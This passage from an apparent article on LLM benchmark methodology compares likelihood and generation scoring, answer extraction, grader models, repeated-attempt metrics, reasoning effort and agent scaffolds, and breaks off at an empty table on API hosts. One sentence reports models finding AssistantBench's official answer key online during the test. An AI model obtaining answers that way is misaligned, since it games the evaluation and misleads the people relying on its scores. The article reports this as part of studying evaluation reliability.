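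A list of only the five most likely tokens is more likely to omit some of the answer options. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a prompt that asked for a score from 1* to 4* and nothing else. ChatGPT replied "Score: 3*". The API's list for the first token had "Score" at 77%, two asterisks at 22%, then "I", "Based" and "3" at 0.06%. The scores 1, 2 and 4 did not appear, so a harness that read only this position could not have compared the four options.

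Scoring the full text of each option is even harder, because the harness needs a probability for every token of an option such as "catabolism", even if the model would never write that word. A list of likely tokens can't supply those probabilities. For a reasoning model, the probabilities right after the prompt are a poor guide anyway, since the model works through the problem before it settles on an answer.

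An evaluator who scores open-weight models by likelihood and proprietary ones by generation can get a badly distorted ranking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found large differences between the two methods, in both directions, on RedSage-Bench.

| Model | Likelihood | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |
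| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not possible through their APIs | Possible |

Gemma leads Qwen by 27 points under likelihood scoring but trails it by 40 under generation scoring. If the two proprietary models were scored on their written replies while Gemma and Qwen were scored by likelihood, Gemma's score would be 41 points higher and Qwen's 27 points lower than under generation scoring. Evaluators who rank open and proprietary models together should therefore normally use generation scoring for every model and focus on reading the replies accurately.

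### Why LLaMA lost 15 points on MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the discrepancy by comparing three implementations of the test on the same models. All three used five worked examples and nearly the same prompt.

MMLU's original code, from a team at Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM took the most probable token from the model's entire vocabulary and gave a point only if it was the correct letter. The version of EleutherAI's harness that the leaderboard used compared the probabilities of complete answers, each with a letter and the option's text.

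| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

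Falcon-40B ranked third with the original code and HELM, but first with the EleutherAI harness. The three weakest models scored 6 to 10 points higher with the full-answer method, perhaps because a weak model can recognise a plausible answer before it can match answers to their letters.

Besides the scoring method, a tokenization fault probably contributed to the 15-point gap. In the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users found that the older harness divided the prompt and answer into tokens incorrectly, which seemed to affect only LLaMA models. One user estimated that a later version of the harness would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average, and put LLaMA-65B at 63.7% after the fix. It isn't clear how much of the gap came from this fault and how much from comparing full answers.

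Contributors rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face reran the models and corrected the leaderboard. Hugging Face had considered whether the fairest method is the one that gives models the highest average score, but objected that limiting the choice to four letters might help weak models too much, since it hides cases where they would have written something else.

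### Twelve models under 26 configurations

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran a larger and more systematic experiment than the MMLU comparison, which covered one benchmark and changed several things at once. He gave 12 open-weight chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 3,679 four-option questions: 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and 679 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each model answered every question under 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these came from four prompts that asked for a written answer, each with the options in six different orders. The other two used length-normalised likelihood. The temperature was always zero, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

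| Option labels and end of prompt | Scoring | Winner | Winning score | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. to D., "Answer with the letter only:" | Generation | Gemma 4 31B in all six orders | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| (A) to (D), "The correct option is" | Generation | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| A) to D), "Your choice:" | Generation | Gemma 4 31B in four, Qwen3 14B in two | 74–75% | 7–27 |
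| 1. to 4., "Answer (1-4):" | Generation | Qwen3 14B in all six | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Options not shown, "Answer:" | Likelihood | Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 1 |
| Same, with "Question:" at the start | Likelihood | Mixtral 8x7B | 61% | 3 |

Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%. Mixtral placed eleventh under the reference configuration (the first prompt in the table, with the options in their original order) but first under one of the likelihood configurations. On average, 29% of model pairs changed order between the reference ranking and another configuration's ranking.

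Parupudi concludes that choosing a harness means choosing a winner. His count of four winners is weaker evidence than it seems because, as he acknowledges, one led by a single question and another by three. The count falls to three without TruthfulQA, where his code always put the correct answer first in the original order. Without the two likelihood configurations, only Gemma and Qwen win. Gemma wins 16 of the 18 configurations with lettered options, so most of the disagreement between the two models comes from the prompt with numbered options.

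Parupudi's most striking result is that switching from letters to digits changed the winner in all six option orders. He treats the labels as the only difference between the two prompts, but their last lines also differ. The letter prompt tells the model to answer "with the letter only", while the digit prompt just ends with "Answer (1-4):". The harness cut every reply off after eight tokens, so a model that began with a full sentence might never have reached its answer. The best score fell from 88% to 63% with digits, and a difference in knowledge seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

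The parsing rules add to the doubt. The harness looked for any standalone digit from 1 to 4, so it might well have read "Answer (1-4): 3" as a 1. It converted letter replies to capitals before searching, so the word "a" could be read as answer A. It scored unreadable replies as wrong. Parupudi's released data include counts of these replies, but he leaves separating them from wrong answers for future work. The result shows that a small change in the prompt can reverse a ranking, but Qwen may have won because it was better at replying with a bare digit.

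Parupudi also concludes that the scoring method matters more than the prompt format or the order of the options. On average, models answered 60% of the questions correctly under all six orders, 40% under all four written formats, and 31% under both scoring methods. But the likelihood prompts did not show the options. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without them, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that listing the options can change how models compare. Parupudi did not test likelihood scoring with the options listed, as in the original MMLU code, so his experiment can't separate the effects of scoring and hiding the options. Gemma's low of 31% almost certainly comes from the two likelihood configurations, since it answered 41% of the questions correctly under all four written formats with the options in their original order.

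His broadest claim is that neighbouring models are practically tied on the questions they answer stably, and that the gaps between them come from unstable questions. A question counts as stable only if the model is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. This criterion is so strict that a model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly under each configuration would get all 26 right only $0.95^{26}\approx 26\%$ of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would be higher. Each pair of neighbouring models had only 72 to 336 questions that were stable for both, or 2% to 9% of the test.

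Parupudi finds that, in the ten pairs of models whose scores differ, questions outside the stable set account for an average of 95.7% of the gap. Those questions also make up an average of 95.8% of the test for these pairs, so a gap spread evenly over all the questions would have produced nearly the same figure. When he pools the questions instead of averaging the pairs, the share is 99.7%, somewhat higher than an even spread would give. The near-ties on the stable questions still deserve attention, but they are not strong evidence that the models are equally good.

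Parupudi tested no proprietary models and says his figures may not carry over to them. The two configurations that use likelihoods would not work through those models' APIs, but other researchers could run the 24 that use written answers.

### Finding the answer in a reply

A search for "Answer:" followed by a letter misses replies such as "The term is homeostasis" and "I would go with D", and it can miss a letter in bold type if the programmer didn't allow for the asterisks. Harnesses therefore try several patterns in turn. *ABCD* (2026) describes the usual procedure for MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. The program first looks for "answer is" and a letter. If that and any other earlier patterns fail, it takes the last standalone letter from A to J, so a reply that ends "as far as I know" could be scored as option I.

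*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the reply as the answer if it is a valid letter, and otherwise searches for an answer from the last line upwards. This works when the model replies with a single letter. Applied literally to longer replies, the rule would extract B from "Because" and A from "Answer: D". Every fallback recovers some answers that a stricter rule would miss, but it may also extract answers the model never gave.

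Some replies remain unreadable. The *ABCD* team chose a random option when a model gave no answer, while *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) counted unreadable replies as wrong, on the ground that they did not answer the question. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, $r$ the share of its replies that the harness can read, and $g$ the average credit for an unreadable reply. If readable and unreadable replies are equally likely to be right, the score is

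$$S=ra+(1-r)g$$

Two hypothetical models, X and Y, can each correctly answer 80% of a set of four-option questions. The harness can extract an answer from 99% of model X's replies and 90% of model Y's.

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Model X | Model Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 79.2% | 72.0% | 7.2 points |
| Guess one of the four options | 79.5% | 74.5% | 5.0 points |
| Leave out | 80.0% | 80.0% | None |

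In a table of twenty models spaced 1.3 points apart, a loss of 7.2 points would move model Y down about five places. Leaving out the unreadable replies looks fairest here only because the example assumes they are typical. If they are mostly attempts at hard questions that ran out of space, omitting them makes the model look better than it is. Counting them as wrong makes sense for someone whose software needs a letter in a fixed place, but in a comparison of the models' knowledge, it confuses knowledge with formatting. The same confusion played a part in the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse.

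In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) demonstrate their evaluation library, AuditKIT, with an example in which extraction changed the ranking of three open-weight models. They asked the models to label 100 short texts as positive or negative. When a reply had to match the correct label almost exactly, Llama 3.1 8B led with 93%, ahead of Qwen2.5 14B with 90% and Llama 2 13B with 58%. When they instead used a pattern to pick the label out of the same replies, Qwen2.5 14B led with 96%, Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 93%, and Llama 2 13B rose to 91%. With only 100 texts, the final differences between the three are not statistically significant, but most of Llama 2 13B's initial deficit was clearly due to the format of its replies.

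*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured extraction errors on a larger scale. The researchers copied the extraction patterns of three popular evaluation frameworks and applied them to replies from the same models, with the same prompts and settings. Llama 3 8B scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems with the three sets of patterns. On a test of common-sense questions, a small InternLM2 model ranked first of ten with one framework's patterns and fifth with another's.

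The team also trained its own extractor models, called xFinder, and checked every method against human labels. The table covers 4,482 replies from eight models to tasks that xFinder had not seen in training. (OpenCompass and UltraEval handle only two of the four types of question.)

| Method | Correct answer extracted | Correct verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval patterns | 39.8% | 70.0% |
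| EleutherAI harness patterns | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| OpenCompass patterns | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Verdicts are more accurate than extraction because an extraction error doesn't always change the verdict. If the model answered B and the correct answer is D, the harness marks the reply wrong whether it extracts B or nothing. Failing to extract an answer lowers the score only when the answer was correct, so the same failure rate lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's.

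These error rates are probably higher than a current comparison would have. The replies came from models of 2024 or earlier, the prompts did not ask for a fixed closing phrase, and the team was testing its own product. On another set of replies, where the prompts did ask for one, the EleutherAI patterns extracted 81.1% correctly. *ABCD* reports that for most models about 98% of replies followed the required format and could be read by its main patterns. The remaining 2% can still matter if most of them come from one or two models.

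*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods with human readers and found that format instructions make answers easier to extract but give the model less room to reason than free-form replies do. The effect of a required format can also depend on the type of prompt. One evaluator in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reads only the last line of each reply. Switching between a plain prompt, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning moved its scores by up to 40 points, with a median of 7 across ten models. Some of that movement came from real changes in the answers, and some from correct answers that were not on the last line.

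An extractor model can handle more varied wording than a pattern can, but it must not answer the question itself, because that can give a weak model credit for the extractor's knowledge. The extraction prompt in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) forbids the extractor to work out the correct answer or judge the reply. If the reply corrects itself, the extractor must take the corrected answer, and it can report that there is no clear answer. Molfese and colleagues found such precautions necessary because their extractor models sometimes picked an answer from a reply that contradicted itself, and sometimes solved the question on their own.

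### Grader models

Unlike an extractor, a grader judges the reply itself. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of how researchers design benchmarks, found in one comparison that the share of benchmarks using a language model as the grader rose by nearly 15 percentage points between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026. Engineering was the only field where the share fell, from 33% to 30%.

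Graders are most reliable when they have a correct answer to compare against. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* tests answer matching, in which the model writes a free answer without seeing the options and a grader model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. The model therefore can't use clues in the options, which on some popular benchmarks are enough for a high score even without the question. Answer matching agreed with human grading much more closely than multiple choice or a grader without a reference did. Small grader models also did well, so the method need not be expensive.

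The choice of grader can change scores considerably, even when the grader has a reference answer. PandaLM, an early model trained for judging, gave the correct verdict on 52% of the replies that Yu and colleagues had people label. The largest JudgeLM model was correct on 78%, and GPT-4 on 84%, or 88% when it reasoned before giving its verdict. Without reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 73% on category labels to 93% on mathematics. These graders are old, and a current one would probably do better, but a benchmark's scores can still shift when its maintainers replace the grader.

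A grader can also misapply the marking scheme. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o gave 2.00 marks for a law exam question worth at most 1.25, which brought the total to 10.35 out of 10. It had marked both parts of the question together instead of only the second. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake on another exam. A harness can easily reject a mark above the maximum, but that check would miss the same mistake on a weaker answer whose combined marks stayed within the limit.

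The harness must then extract a verdict from the grader's reply, which raises the same problems as extracting an answer from the model's output. Guo and colleagues examined 131 grader configurations in OpenCompass. In 27 of them, the grader sees a question with lettered options, and the harness takes the first A or B in the grader's reply as the verdict. If the grader starts by answering the question, the harness could mistake the letter of that answer for a verdict.

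Researchers check a grader by having people mark a sample of the same replies without seeing the grader's marks. Guo and colleagues did this for Grok 4.6, which they used to classify which instruction a model had followed. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with Grok on 98.8% of 1,568 replies, and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 97.7%. Three people then labelled 100 other replies, and Grok matched them on all 99 on which they were unanimous. A perfect result on 99 replies is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Deciding which instruction a model followed is easier than judging an essay or a proof.

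A model grader's overall agreement with human judges can hide differences between types of answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared a Qwen grader with human judgements of 1,288 short answers. Agreement was best for dates and numbers and poor for people's jobs, where the reference might list several jobs and the reply only some of them. In those cases, the grader was more lenient than people.

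Leniency changes a ranking if it favours some models more than others. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. The grader accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers because they are fluent and detailed, but only 2% of the second's. The first model then scores 82.0% and the second 80.4%, a gap of 1.6 points, even though the grader is at least 98% accurate for both. An evaluator should therefore check how often the grader agrees with people separately for each model, or at least for each family of models.

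Comparing a grader's marks with people's can also show whether the grader favours models from its own family. It does if it marks them higher than people do, and by a wider margin than it does for other models. A higher mark alone isn't evidence of bias, because the related model may be better. If the grader gives a related model 85% and a rival 80%, while people give them 82% and 80%, the bias is three percentage points.

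Arora and colleagues warn that favouritism towards related models may have affected one of their own tests, in which Llama 3 8B graded answers to questions about Nvidia's annual report. It gave 83% to Llama 3.1 8B, its closest relative, and 87% to the older Llama 2 13B. These totals show no obvious favouritism, but the difference is within the margin of error and there were no human marks to compare them with. The agreement between Grok, Claude and GPT-6 doesn't show whether they favour related models either, because none of the replies they classified came from a Grok, Claude or GPT model. In a ranking that includes all the leading developers, almost any strong grader will be related to one of the models being ranked. Using graders from several developers can show whether the order depends on the grader, but only human marks can show whether the graders share a bias.

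## Reasoning effort, repeated attempts and tools

Even with a fixed prompt and a reliable way to read the answers, one model can get different scores on the same test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition with 30 questions a year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 48.3% on the 2025 edition with low reasoning effort, 76.7% with medium and 86.7% with high.

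The limit on reply length also affects scores. A model that needs 30,000 tokens to work through a problem can't finish under a limit of 16,000, so the harness will probably find no answer to score. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, even though the answer is a single letter.

Tools can raise a score further. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own on that test, which has 2,500 expert-written questions. With tools such as code execution and web search, it scored 38.6%. Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several AI agents, scored 44.4%. Web access can also let a model find the answer key. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases in which a model found the official answer online while taking AssistantBench, a test of web research.

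### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Because sampling is random, evaluators often ask each question several times. They can turn the replies into a score in three ways:

- The single-attempt average, or pass@1, is the share of all attempts that are correct.
- Success in any of $k$ attempts, or pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of the $k$ attempts is correct.
- A majority vote, or cons@k, takes the most common answer among the $k$ attempts and scores only that answer.

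Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of five questions.

| Correct answer | The model's five answers | Attempts correct | Any of five | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 | Right | Right |
| 45 | 45, 45, 45, 30, 18 | 3 | Right | Right |
| 7 | 7, 7, 9, 3, 11 | 2 | Right | Right |
| 80 | 80, 16, 16, 16, 5 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 200 | 150, 150, 150, 90, 150 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |
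| **Score** | | **44%** | **80%** | **60%** |

A steadier model might answer three of the questions correctly every time and the other two wrongly every time. It would score 60% on all three measures, beating the first model on the single-attempt average, tying with it on the vote and losing to it on success in any of five attempts.

If the attempts are independent and each has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of at least one success is

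$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k makes little sense for multiple choice, because five random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* defines pass@k in terms of an "oracle verifier" that recognises a correct solution. Programmers sometimes have something close to this in automatic tests, but someone asking a medical question does not. Voting works without a verifier but requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters.

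Averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise but doesn't tend to raise it. Balunovic and colleagues average four attempts per question, and Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual for GPQA-Diamond. With pass@k, more attempts can only raise the score.

### Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU, using a form of voting to get Gemini Ultra's score. The model reasoned through each question 32 times. If enough of the attempts agreed on an answer, Google used that answer. Otherwise, Google used the model's most probable answer, given without reasoning. Google used separate validation questions to choose how much agreement to require.

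| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most probable answer, no voting | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 attempts, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five worked examples, and Gemini led by about as much with 32 attempts and the fallback. The public comparison used Gemini's score with 32 attempts and the fallback but GPT-4's score with five examples. The technical report's main table gave both models' scores under each method, but Google showed only the mismatched pair on its product page and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

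The bottom row uses Google's procedure for both models. Voting over 32 attempts without the fallback raised Gemini only to 85.0%, so the fallback accounted for the other five points. The fallback may have suited Gemini better than GPT-4. About a week after the launch, The Decoder reported that Microsoft had got 90.10% from GPT-4 with its own elaborate prompting method.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", meaning that each answer was chosen by a vote over 64 attempts. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing this score with a single-attempt score for o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures.

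| Model | Single attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not given |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |

On single attempts, o3-mini led Grok 3 by about nine points and Grok 3 mini by about five. The five-point gap is less than two questions on a 30-question test. The figures for Grok 3 mini look sound, since Balunovic and colleagues measured it at 81.7% with high effort. The chart gave no vote score for o3-mini, so it doesn't show which of the three models would have led with voting. Of xAI's two models, the smaller one scored higher on single attempts but lower with voting.

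Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had mixed the two measures in an earlier chart, but it gave the extra attempts to the losing model. The chart showed o3-mini (high) scoring higher with one attempt than the older o1 (medium) did with 64. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* criticized xAI's charts more generally, arguing that without an explanation of their shaded regions, readers could not tell how much each model had cost to run. A vote over 64 attempts costs roughly 64 times as much as one attempt.

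### What "high" means

Reasoning-effort labels such as "high" rank the settings of one model, so giving different models the same label does not give them the same amount of reasoning. When Kapoor and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "high", they used the default limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens in LiteLLM, a software library that connects to many companies' APIs. They also ran OpenAI's o4-mini at "high", but OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its settings allow. The labels themselves also vary. Epoch AI's 2026 data include DeepSeek V4 Pro at "max", GPT-5.4 Pro at "xhigh" and a Grok 4.3 beta at "high". Some hosting companies ignore the label altogether.

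More reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort settings for four models in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy in 21. In their abstract, they describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, chance would produce an equal or lower score at least half the time. The result suggests that the extra reasoning helped little on these tasks, many of which depend on using tools, whereas on AIME it nearly doubled o3-mini's score.

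### Score against cost

An evaluator could give every model the same number of tokens, although companies divide text into tokens differently and a fixed limit penalises a model that reasons at length. OpenAI doesn't publish its token budgets, so the evaluator may only be able to count the tokens afterwards.

A comparison at equal cost is more relevant to a buyer, but prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. That drop would have changed the results of an equal-cost comparison, even though the model was the same.

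Running every model at its maximum settings shows the most it can do. However, this favours developers that sell very expensive settings, and it requires a rule about what counts as part of the model. If Grok 4 Heavy qualifies, the developer of a rival model could reasonably ask for its answers to be chosen by a vote over 64 samples.

The remaining option is to plot score against cost. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores at least as well for less money, or better for the same money. The table lists six of the models that Balunovic and colleagues ran in 2025, with each model's average score over four mathematics competitions and the cost of one run through a competition.

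| Model | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 91.3% | $4.83 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 90.6% | $0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | $7.56 |
| GPT OSS 120B (high) | 89.3% | $0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | $5.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 77.3% | $9.09 |

Only GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast are on the frontier. GPT-5 scores 0.7 points higher but costs about 27 times as much, which a ranking by score alone would not show.

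Kapoor and colleagues draw a stricter frontier that accounts for buyers splitting tasks between two models. If one model scores 40% for $1 a task and another scores 80% for $5, sending half the tasks to each gives 60% for $3 on average. A third model that scores 55% for $3 is therefore not worth using, even though neither of the others beats it on both score and cost.

Leaderboards now often list one model at several settings. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* entry for high effort has a capabilities index of 140, and its entry for low effort has 137. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* declares no overall winner, but recommends o3 at medium or high effort for the highest accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta* page, the site compares non-reasoning models only with each other, but compares reasoning models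 with both kinds. Separate entries make the settings visible, but a ranking of twenty entries may contain far fewer than twenty models, and a model listed at four settings can push a rival down four places.

### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold, also called a harness, gives a model tools, handles its errors and controls when it stops. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real software problems. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on this test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. It considers the scaffold the biggest influence on the test's results. On SWE-bench Pro, a related test, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

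Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare models and scaffolds, which they reran on nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, which tests website use, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Scaffolds written for a specific benchmark usually beat HAL's general-purpose one. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

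*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced a gap between scaffolds in HAL's published results on a third benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, to the grading. On tasks that involve a flight database, the general-purpose scaffold had trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general-purpose scaffold often stopped without triggering that. HAL had graded only 51% of that scaffold's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that a model can pass by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 of the supposed failures the model had made the required change.

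Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the recorded token use in 70 of 134 runs. HAL listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it changes which models are on the frontier. HAL's maintainers confirmed the faults and posted warnings in October 2026, but by early November they had not recalculated the costs. HAL's finding that the most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of nine benchmarks therefore needs rechecking.

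In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in four scaffolds that work with any of them. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each combination of model and scaffold solved. The last column gives results for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average of the four | Developer's product |
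|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 40.9% | 49.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | 39.3% | Not run |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.1% | Not run |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 6.7% | Not run |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT leads by 19 tasks in PI, which is almost certainly too large a gap to be chance. An evaluator who had used only OpenHands would have ranked Claude first, even though GPT leads in the other three scaffolds and when each model runs in its developer's product.

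Li and colleagues read the logs to find out why. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs across two of their three benchmarks stalled on a final command that never returned. GPT usually set its own time limits. OpenHands ends a run if the model repeats the same failing action, which stopped 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi kept sending an edit command without its required content. GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

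Other studies find that scaffolds have smaller effects on scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in Codex and in the OpenClaw scaffold, but running it in Codex cost less.

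Epoch AI thinks scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in seven scaffolds, and whether its results support this depends on how success is defined. Under one definition, models with lower average scores tended to be more sensitive to the scaffold (the correlation between score and sensitivity was −0.73). When success meant full credit on a task, the correlation was +0.16.

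### A common scaffold or each developer's own

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how far agent benchmarks can support a ranking of models, as distinct from a ranking of model–scaffold pairs. They treat each effort setting as a separate model. For $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

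Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but doesn't change $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is as large as $\sigma_M^2$, the reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks there are. With four scaffolds, the maximum is 0.8.

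Across 22 benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for pairs of a model and a scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. Adding any number of similar tasks while keeping the same scaffolds would raise reliability for models by at most about 0.10. Nine of the benchmarks come from HAL, so the grading fault that Liu found may explain some of the apparent effect of scaffolds on the airline test.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, to compare models, and leading products, such as Claude Code, to find out the most that current systems can do. A standard scaffold makes tests easier to repeat and works for models whose developers offer no product of their own, but it still favours some models, as Claude's drop from OpenHands to PI shows. A score from a developer's product reflects the company's engineering as well as its model, and the product is not always the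 model's best scaffold. Claude got its highest score with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but GPT did not get its highest score with Codex on any of them. To rank models, it seems better to run all of them in several common scaffolds and publish each result along with the average. Someone choosing a product should compare complete products on the kind of work they plan to use it for.

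### Tasks left out

Agent benchmarks are expensive and hard to run, so evaluators sometimes leave tasks out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model solves 334 of 477 problems, or 70.0%. On all 500, its score would be between 66.8%, if it failed the missing 23, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. In a crowded table, several other models could score within that range, although the true score is probably near 70% if the missing problems are typical.

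Li and colleagues reran tasks that had infrastructure failures and gave zero to any that still had no valid result. Under that rule, the same model would score 66.8%. Some models also lack results for whole benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. An average over all of HAL's benchmarks would therefore cover eight tests for that model and nine for some other models.

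## Differences between API providers

Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access through their own APIs. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested how much the choice of host affects the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 through each host 32 times, with reasoning effort set to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the first median scores and the revised ones of 20 August, after some hosts had fixed faults.

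| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
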